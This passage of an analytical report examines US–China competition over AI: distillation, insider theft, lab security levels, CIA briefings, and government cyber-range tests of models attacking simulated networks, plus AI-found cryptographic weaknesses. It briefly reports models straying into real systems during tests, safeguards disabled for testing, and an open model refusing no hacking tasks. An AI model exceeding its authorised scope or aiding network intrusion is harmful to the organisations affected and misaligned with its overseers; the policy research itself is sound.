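The autumn of 2026 was a rough test of this dispute, because American companies got better at blocking distillation. During that period Z.AI fell behind schedule and the gap in one general ranking widened, which favours the American view. But in December, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had done as well as Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated company networks. That favours the Chinese view, unless Moonshot had collected what it needed before the restrictions tightened. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount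 of data from another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, to train the earlier Kimi K3.

Distillation is a doubtful case of state espionage. AsiaOne reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheap enough for factories, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Beijing could have known what the companies were doing without having ordered it.

Some of the defences do resemble counterintelligence. NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, to share information with other companies, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The altered answers would make the rival's model worse without the rival learning that it had been noticed. But the agencies say that Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such tricks. A developer could make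 smaller changes that are harder to spot, but these would also do less damage. If a developer suspects the wrong account, an honest customer gets worse answers.

### Theft by insiders

The best-documented thefts are by insiders, because prosecutors had to prove them in court. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the computer systems that train its AI models. According to the US Justice Department, he stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. He copied text into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. During this time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. A colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China.

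In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In US law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Ding had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, and wrote that he wanted to help China match international standards in computing infrastructure. His lawyers argued that Google had not treated the documents as secrets, because thousands of its employees could open them.

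The methods Ding took were in documents describing Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one machine for training models. The case supports RAND's view that methods are harder to guard than weights, because a few thousand pages of text take up a tiny fraction of a terabyte and Google did not discover the uploads until December 2023.

Ding's case is weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence. Prosecutors did not need to show that the MSS had recruited him, and he seems to have wanted to get rich from his own company, with state support if he could get it. American companies also fear that employees will take secrets to domestic rivals. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied its secrets before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

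Searching for disloyal employees can also do harm. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. American AI companies employ many researchers born in China, and those who feel unwelcome might legally take their knowledge back to China.

### Foreign intelligence services and AI companies

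Former officials told a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). CSET makes a similar complaint in its summary of an article on AI and counterintelligence, and accuses both Russia and China of economic espionage against AI companies. The security company CrowdStrike said in June that hackers linked to China were the biggest espionage threat to technology companies, but AI developers are only a small part of that industry, and CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers.

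The former officials may know of classified cases, but the public ones do not clearly involve a foreign service. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned about the company's technology. OpenAI's executives thought he was a private individual. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release (*Closing the AI Security Gap*). Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to The Week's *AI arms race*. Using a model in this way is much less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can shut off the access.

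Model weights have leaked, but in the best-known cases the developer had already shared them. Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public forum in 2023, a week after Meta began giving it to selected researchers. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French company's models. Nobody has publicly shown that a state stole a frontier model's weights, but a careful thief might leave no sign, since the developer would still have its own copy.

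### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defined five levels of protection for model weights, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
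| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These levels are expert judgements, and the experts sometimes disagreed significantly. Nobody has tested them by mounting a hundred-person attack on an AI company.

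On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* notes that the rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. The rating is still quite credible, because Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic had also acknowledged in August that its defences were not enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques.

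Level 3 should keep out a criminal gang but not a determined Chinese or Russian intelligence service. An attack that cost $10 million and had a one in five chance of success would be worth trying against a model that cost $78 million to train, because the expected saving is nearly $16 million. Frontier models now cost far more than $78 million to train.

The companies also have secrets worth stealing besides their models' weights. US officials disclosed that both companies had developed software that could break some of the encryption protecting banks, communications and national security information. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", though officials said the danger was not immediate or widespread. A spy who learned how the software worked would not need a copy of the model that helped create it.

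Rosen thinks stronger security would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow research. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older forum post, estimates that level 5 might take five years of research and development. A company would bear most of this burden itself, even though much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country as a whole. This is a good argument for regulation. Anne Neuberger told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She was one of the experts RAND consulted, so her view and RAND's are not entirely independent.

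A company that believes it is racing China has a reason to put off these measures. But if its models become more capable and its security doesn't improve, a thief stands to gain more by stealing them.

### How China protects its AI companies

Anyone can download the weights of many of China's best models, so China's known protective measures concern people more than weights. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared the travelers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them for leverage, as China believes it did with Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the United States' request. Those who went anyway had to report their plans in advance and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. The Information reported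 a month later that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely.

In 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while regulators examined the company's sale to Meta. Manus had moved from China to Singapore.

Travel limits make it harder for the CIA to meet potential sources. They also help China keep skilled people and promising companies, which it would want to do even if no foreign intelligence service were interested in them. The Manus case looks more like an example of this than of counterintelligence. The travel advice came over a year before Michael Ellis spoke publicly about new targets in the private sector, so it cannot have been a response to his speech, though Beijing could have suspected the CIA's interest without it. The limits also have a drawback, since researchers who stay at home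 hear less about what foreigners are doing.

### The CIA's briefings for American AI companies

On 8 December 2026, The Washington Post cited one current and two former US officials as saying that the CIA was giving top-secret intelligence and analysis to leading American AI companies to help them stay ahead of China. A new CIA unit tells the companies about China's AI strategy, where China is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its intelligence services are trying to get, according to *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026).

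According to two of these officials, the briefings go to Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company. The newspaper could not confirm which of them take part or how detailed the briefings are. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that the CIA declined to comment and that the companies either also declined or did not reply. The current official said that Congress knew about the arrangement. The unit therefore probably exists, but there is no public evidence that its briefings have changed any company's research or security.

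Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied the next day that her government was "gravely concerned" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026*, 2026). She accused American intelligence agencies of having "mischaracterized competition as a security issue" and of stealing other countries' trade secrets. She said that China would protect its companies' rights, but announced no countermeasure.

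### Counterintelligence or economic espionage

Telling a company which of its technologies Chinese spies want is counterintelligence. American agencies have long warned companies about threats to their intellectual property. Days before the Post's report, Rosen had called for AI companies to receive classified threat assessments. The companies could use this help because their defences are at or below level 3.

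Telling companies how Chinese developers are progressing is different, because it can reveal those developers' secrets. If the CIA says only that China hopes to have a certain kind of model by the spring, it is sharing a forecast. If it says that Moonshot spent six months on a training method and gave up, an American company could save six months by not trying it. Even if the company never saw a stolen document, it would have gained a commercial advantage from a Chinese company's secret, which is the main harm in economic espionage.

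The CIA has long avoided stealing secrets for particular American companies. According to TechSpot, presidents and CIA directors thought spies should serve national security and feared that favouring some companies would distort the market. The CIA declined to say how the briefings fit with President Biden's 2022 order against such spying. It could argue that it both collected and shared the information for national security. That argument is easier to make for AI than for most products, but a government could make it for almost any industry it considered strategic.

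The CIA set a precedent during the Cold War when it stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors, who used them to design aircraft and missiles that could defeat Soviet ones. But those contractors were making weapons for the government, while AI companies sell similar models to governments, businesses and the public. Intelligence that improves a model therefore also improves a commercial product.

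The arrangement appears to be both counterintelligence and, at least in its effects, economic espionage. The balance between the two depends on how detailed the briefings on China's progress are, which the Post could not establish.

The briefings may also give the MSS a new target. If only a dozen people in Beijing know that a training run failed, an American executive's notes about it could help the MSS find the CIA's source. The CIA may avoid written notes by briefing a few cleared employees in a secure room, but an American company that suddenly abandoned a line of research could still reveal that it knew about the failure.

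### Whether the two states' policies depend on each other

American and Chinese policies depend on each other most clearly in the protection of AI. American limits on chip sales gave Chinese developers another reason to distil, because distillation saves computing power. Washington responded with the Kratsios memo, the talks in Chengdu and the September advisory. The new CIA unit is even stronger evidence for the third test than these responses, because it requires staff and would have no purpose without a Chinese rival.

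Some of the behaviour on both sides would continue without the rivalry. Distillation saves money even for developers with plenty of chips, and employees stole trade secrets long before anyone worried about an AI race.

The fourth test requires that the gains cancel out, and whether they do depends on what the rival takes. Distillation and stolen methods give the follower some of the leader's progress, so the leader pays to develop abilities that it cannot keep to itself. For some kinds of hacking, a rival may no longer need to steal a model. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in the British tests cost about $42, and that the model refused none of the testers' hacking tasks. An intelligence service that can download such a model gains little by stealing Claude Mythos 5 for the same work.

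The cancellation is incomplete, though, because a stolen model does not come with the computers to run it. A country that can run 25 times as many copies of the same model as its rival can still do far more research with it. The United States is also unlikely to gain as much from spying on Chinese developers as China can from spying on American ones, since China is behind and has fewer advances worth copying. American spying may be more useful for measuring how far ahead the United States is.

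Better security would make the gains less likely to cancel out. If American developers reached level 5 and blocked most distillation, they would keep more of their lead, and the competition would look less like an arms race in the biologists' sense.

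## Controlled tests of whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The offence–defence balance affects how hard an arms race is to stop. Suppose a state can protect a network for $1 million and a rival must spend $10 million to break in. Each state can then protect itself without matching the other's spending on attack. If the costs are reversed, a state that only defends itself falls behind, and it may break into the rival's networks to learn what the rival is planning. Jervis called it "doubly dangerous" when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

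When an intelligence service uses AI to look for software flaws, it is already hard to tell whether it is preparing to attack or defend. Whether attackers also have the advantage can be partly measured, and government testers published a good deal of evidence on this in 2026.

### One flaw, two uses

Attackers and defenders look for software flaws in the same way, so a model that is good at finding them helps both. An attacker who finds a flaw writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. A developer who finds it writes, tests and releases a fix, which every user then has to install. The outcome depends on who finds the flaw first and how long the fix takes to reach everyone.

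Releasing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find it, then use it against people who have not updated. AI makes this comparison faster, so users have less time to update.

Defenders also have to find the same flaws as the attacker. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker knows ten of them. If the developer fixes 900 at random, the chance that all ten are gone is only about 35 per cent. If the developer fixes 990, the chance is about 90 per cent. Finding most of the flaws may therefore do little to stop a determined spy unless the developer finds nearly all of them.

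### Attacks on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, on which Kimi K3 lagged, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range within weeks of Mythos Preview.

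AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on security. The hardest is Zero Energy. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), explains that the range's designers worked out likely threats to the network, had the design reviewed for security, and planted no route for an attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

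| Range | Design | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Company network, weak defences, planted route | Best American models 6 or 7 of 10; Kimi K3 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Seven-step attack on industrial controls | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Small company network, stronger security | Kimi K3.1 Pro 3 of 10; Claude Mythos 5 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, harder version | As above, but more difficult | Kimi K3.1 Pro once; Claude Mythos 5 never |
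| Zero Energy | Reviewed design, no planted route | Both Astra models every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro never |

With only ten attempts per model, a difference of one success means little, but the gap between succeeding on every attempt and succeeding on none is much too large to be luck.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

AISI also measures progress with shorter tasks, each testing a skill such as taking a program apart to see how it works. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the autumn of 2025, that was 16 minutes.

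In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by almost six. Results from METR, a research organisation that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

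Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and almost reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could estimate the length of task these models can complete only because it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a length.

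More computing power also makes a given model a better hacker. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that each tenfold increase in the computing used per attempt let a model complete about the same number of extra attack steps, with no sign of a plateau. This favours rich attackers, such as the intelligence services of large states, but also rich defenders.

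### Chinese models

The Chinese models in these tests have improved quickly. On the Chrome flaws that UK AISI and CAISI used in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, counting partial progress towards an exploit, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's successor, released in October, matched June's Claude Mythos 5 on three ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones.

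*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on the ranges, perhaps because getting through a network depends on stolen passwords and careless settings as well as on exploits. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to recover that ability.

The US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreigners from using Mythos, but by November anybody could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Martin says the NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Open-weight models usually lag closed ones by four to seven months. If that holds, an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027, counting from September 2026, when outside testers were already assessing GPT-6 Astra.

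Price also matters when an attacker wants to try many targets. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### What the simulations leave out

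None of these networks had active defenders, and on The Last Ones a model could set off any number of alarms without penalty. The testers also disabled the American models' safeguards, so the public versions might refuse the same requests. Thesis9 notes that a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy.

An outside assessment of GPT-6 Astra suggests how much active defenders might matter. The security company Irregular compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks in several skills. GPT-6 Astra's success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate in evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, was 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent. Evasion matters most for long-term spying. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

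The consulting firm Booz Allen, which sells cyber security services to the US government, tested nine American and nine Chinese models against a defended network. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to complete control. Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that adding a cheap program overturned the firm's ranking. An attacker would use such software, so testing models without it can be a poor guide to which are dangerous.

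Real networks can also be easier to enter than simulated ones. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta strayed into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The simulations are therefore a fair guide to what AI can do against an organisation that neglects its security, but a much weaker guide to what it can do against a ministry with a good security team.

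### Project Glasswing and the rush to fix flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old.

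At the time of the announcement, however, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. They fixed flaws faster afterwards. Later that month Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. In November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of the Linux kernel had fixed more than 1,000 in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

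Smaller organisations can do this too. AISI had several models search its computing platform for weaknesses, and one found that an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data by combining five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks defenders still cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and the attacker loses little when one fails. A defender's program may get no signal that it has made the network safer, and it acts on systems that people are using. A bad fix can shut down a hospital's computers as thoroughly as an attack, so a person has to consider each change and take responsibility for it. Chismon recommends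 that organisations begin with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat intelligence, and says making automatic defence safe is still an unsolved problem.

### When the stock of usable flaws falls

Suppose attackers and defenders together find 100 flaws a month in the software that a government uses. The government fixes 90 per cent of them after an average of 60 days. The other 10 per cent stay open until it replaces the software, after an average of 36 months. The stock of usable flaws eventually settles at

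stock = found per month × (share fixed × days until fixed ÷ 30 + share never fixed × months until replacement)

which is 100 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 36), or 540. If AI triples the number of flaws found, the stock depends on how the government responds:

| Change | Found per month | Share fixed | Days until fixed | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 90% | 60 | 540 |
| AI finds more, nothing else changes | 300 | 90% | 60 | 1,620 |
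| Fixes come three times as fast | 300 | 90% | 20 | 1,260 |
| Nearly all flaws get fixed | 300 | 99% | 60 | 702 |
| Both improvements | 300 | 99% | 20 | 306 |

Patching faster does little on its own, because most existing flaws are never fixed. The government also has to reach its forgotten servers and old software. Intruders already exploit these unfixed flaws. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, many of them using Artex, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

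The example is pessimistic in counting every discovered flaw as usable, since a flaw known only to the developer does little harm. It also assumes that searchers can keep finding 300 flaws a month. If the software contains 6,000 old flaws and programmers add 50 new ones a month, searchers will run out of old flaws after two years and then find only 50 a month. Even if fixing never improves, the stock will eventually settle at 270, half its original level. But if programmers using AI write so much more code that they add 200 flaws a month, the stock will settle at 1,080, double the original level. The lasting effect of AI may therefore depend as much on the quality of new code as on the speed of fixes.

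### Machine-checked proofs

Developers can also prove that a program does not have certain flaws. Ordinary testing tries only examples, because even a small program has too many possible inputs to try them all. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. A mathematical proof can cover every value at once, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step to make sure the proof contains no mistakes.

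Such proofs used to take so much work that few developers attempted them. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.

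This is the best evidence that AI could favour defence in the long run, because even a model that helps attackers find flaws developers have missed can't find a flaw that doesn't exist. The proofs are narrow, though. The RISC-V proof does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and a proof about a library's memory use would not stop an intruder with a stolen password. The 123 libraries are also a tiny fraction of the software that governments rely on.

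### Cryptography and stored secrets

Fixing a flaw protects only what happens after the fix. That is enough for most software, but replacing broken encryption doesn't protect messages that a rival has already copied.

Suppose a foreign ministry needs its messages to stay secret for 25 years and would take five years to replace its encryption. If a rival learns to break the old encryption in ten years, it can read every message it copied during the replacement, and the newest of those should have stayed secret for another 20 years.

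In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK that effectively halves the strength of its key. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack.

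Halving a key's strength cuts the work of breaking it by far more than half. If breaking a key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, halving its strength reduces that to 2⁶⁴. At a trillion steps per second, the time needed falls from about ten billion billion years to seven months.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had put it into use. This was a clear gain for defence, because a weak scheme will not become a standard. Even if HAWK had been in use, breaking it would not have exposed old secrets, because breaking a signature scheme lets an attacker forge new messages but not read stored ones. But the same ability could be used to find a weakness in encryption that people already use.

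By December OpenAI and Anthropic had found such weaknesses, and the US government had issued a public warning. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Three days later, according to Martin, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption.

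The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but not slow down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The record of Chinese models supports her argument. If they trail American models by four to eight months, a pause in the United States would give defenders only a few extra months, but replacing encryption takes years. Defenders also need the research to know which systems to replace first.

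The NSA has a stronger case if it is asking for secrecy rather than for the work to stop. A rival can immediately use a published attack to read messages it has stored, and its mathematicians can learn where to look just from the news that an attack exists. But the NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. A small team working with the agency could help it replace weak encryption at home while it reads other countries' messages, and Beijing would have good reason to suspect that it was doing both. Chen Yixin's article shows that Chinese officials were already worried about American hacking models before these discoveries.

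### Whether the attacker's advantage will last

A rise in attacks since September 2026 has weakened one argument against the view that AI favours attackers. Before then, software companies were issuing fixes at record rates while the NCSC saw no comparable rise in attacks. The argument may still hold for organisations that update quickly and watch their networks closely, since AI-assisted attackers have mostly succeeded against those that do neither.

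Horne's account suggests that attackers have a temporary advantage. He says AI can find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale but has not invented new ways to attack. Developers can fix old weaknesses, and machine-checked proofs can keep some of them from coming back. Project Glasswing also relies on the hope that defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, but its head start was much shorter than Anthropic expected. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations they had to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

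Chismon's argument suggests that part of attackers' advantage will last, because it comes from how organisations work. Better models will not make a hospital willing to let software change its systems unsupervised, or give a small supplier the money to replace an old server. Attackers will probably keep their advantage over such organisations for many years, but lose it much sooner against large technology companies and well-run government networks. A rival's suppliers, local authorities and universities will therefore increasingly be the easiest targets for intelligence services. Stolen copies of encrypted messages are an exception, because the defender can do nothing later to protect them.

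The balance also depends on what intelligence services do with the flaws they find. A fix for Linux protects Chinese servers as well as American ones, so a service that reports a flaw gives up a way to spy, as the NSA would have done if it had reported EternalBlue. Keeping the flaw secret leaves the service's own country exposed if somebody else finds it. If a rival or criminal has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the same flaw, the chance over six months is 26 per cent. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30 per cent, the six-month chance is 88 per cent, and a cautious service would report the flaw so that it could be fixed.

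## Conflict data, war games and surveys on whether AI espionage escalates

The fifth test requires a plausible path from spying to sabotage or force. Records of past arms races and hacking show how often states have taken such a path. War games and surveys add some evidence on how officials, citizens and AI models behave in hypothetical crises.

### Arms races and war

Wallace greatly overstated the link between arms races and war when he found that 23 of 28 disputes preceded by an arms race ended in war. The political scientist Paul Diehl could not reproduce the result in 1983. He also objected that most of the support came from the two world wars, because Wallace had counted each pair of countries in them as a separate case. In 1997 Susan Sample applied Diehl's measure of arms races to a larger set of disputes and again found a link, though a weaker one.

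| Researcher | Wars in disputes after an arms race | Wars in other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's difference could easily be due to chance. If arms races and war were unrelated, a difference as large as Sample's would arise about three times in 10,000. In her data, disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely to end in war as other disputes, but about three-quarters of them still ended without one.

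All three studies start from disputes, so they miss any that an arms race prevented. Suppose 100 pairs of states arm against each other, which deters all but ten disputes, and five of the ten end in war. Another 100 pairs do not arm, and have 50 disputes and ten wars. In this example arming halves the number of wars, but a researcher who looked only at disputes would call arms races dangerous, because half the disputes between pairs that armed ended in war, compared with a fifth of those between pairs that did not.

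Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made disputes and war more likely rather than deterring them. The result held after they allowed for the possibility that hostility causes both arming and fighting.

In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that arms races raised the risk of war only between states that were already long-standing rivals. The United States and China are rivals by most definitions, so an arms race between them would be the more dangerous kind. But these studies measured troop numbers and military budgets, and nobody knows whether a build-up of spying tools has the same effect.

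*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) is more reassuring. Using data on 161 countries over 75 years, it finds that higher military spending does not make conflict more likely in the short run. A 12 per cent increase, the average yearly change in the data, lowers the likelihood of conflict ten years later by about 2 per cent. This is only half a percentage point, because the countries were in conflict 26 per cent of the time. The long-run effect is a 3.6 per cent fall for democracies and a 0.84 per cent rise for autocracies.

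Most of the conflicts in their data are civil wars, and they find no significant effect in either direction for direct conflict between two states. They also measure spending in general, which can rise without any reaction from a rival. Both findings could therefore be right, because an ordinary rise in a defence budget may do no harm even if two rivals arming rapidly against each other raise the risk of war.

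### Cyber arms races

In *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races*, Craig and Valeriano (2016) applied the idea of an arms race to hacking. They studied the rivalries between the United States and Iran and between North and South Korea. Because outsiders cannot count a state's malicious code, Craig and Valeriano measured budgets and staff.

The inflation-adjusted budget of the US government's civilian cyber security division rose from $346.5 million in 2009 to $810 million in 2014, about 18 per cent a year. US Cyber Command's budget rose from $124 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, about 38 per cent a year, while total defence spending fell. Iran's published cyber security budget rose from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015.

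They also looked for signs that each side was reacting to the other. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had destroyed 984 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Most specialists think the United States and Israel made it. Iran set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace in March 2012, and that August it wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. In January 2013 an American general called Iran "a force to be reckoned with" and announced plans for 1,000 more cyber staff.

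Craig and Valeriano conclude that both pairs of states were in cyber arms races. The exchange that began with Stuxnet is a clearer case of states responding to each other's moves than most of what the United States and China did in 2025 and 2026. It also went from sabotage to more sabotage, because Iran was responding to physical damage to its nuclear programme.

The case for an arms race is weaker on the first test. Iran's cyber security budget in 2015 was about 4 per cent of what US Cyber Command had received the year before, so the two efforts were hardly comparable. American spending was also a response to Russia and China, and Craig and Valeriano do not require all of it to be aimed at Iran. The same American figures could therefore equally be evidence of a race with China, but the comparison would also need figures for Chinese spending, which Beijing does not publish.

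### How often hacking provokes a stronger response

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness built the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which lists publicly known cyber operations between pairs of rival states. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used it to study what happened after each of 272 operations between 2000 and 2016.

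| Cyber response within a year | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 183 | 67% |
| Low-level, such as defacing a website | 54 | 20% |
| More serious | 35 | 13% |

Responses usually matched the severity of the original operation and rarely exceeded it. Espionage led to little escalation. In 25 of the 35 more serious cases, the United States was responding to repeated Russian or Chinese hacking. American operators typically waited in the rival's network, gathered intelligence and then struck at a specific threat.

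States also used hacking as a substitute for force. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, a flood of internet traffic overwhelmed the websites of Turkish state-owned banks and government bodies. The paper treats this as Russia's way of responding without firing missiles at Turkish bases.

The dataset's creators wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that they had originally expected hacking to make rivals more hostile, so they did not set out to find restraint. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* introduces a later version of the dataset with 433 incidents, of which 61 per cent are espionage and 28 per cent are simple disruption.

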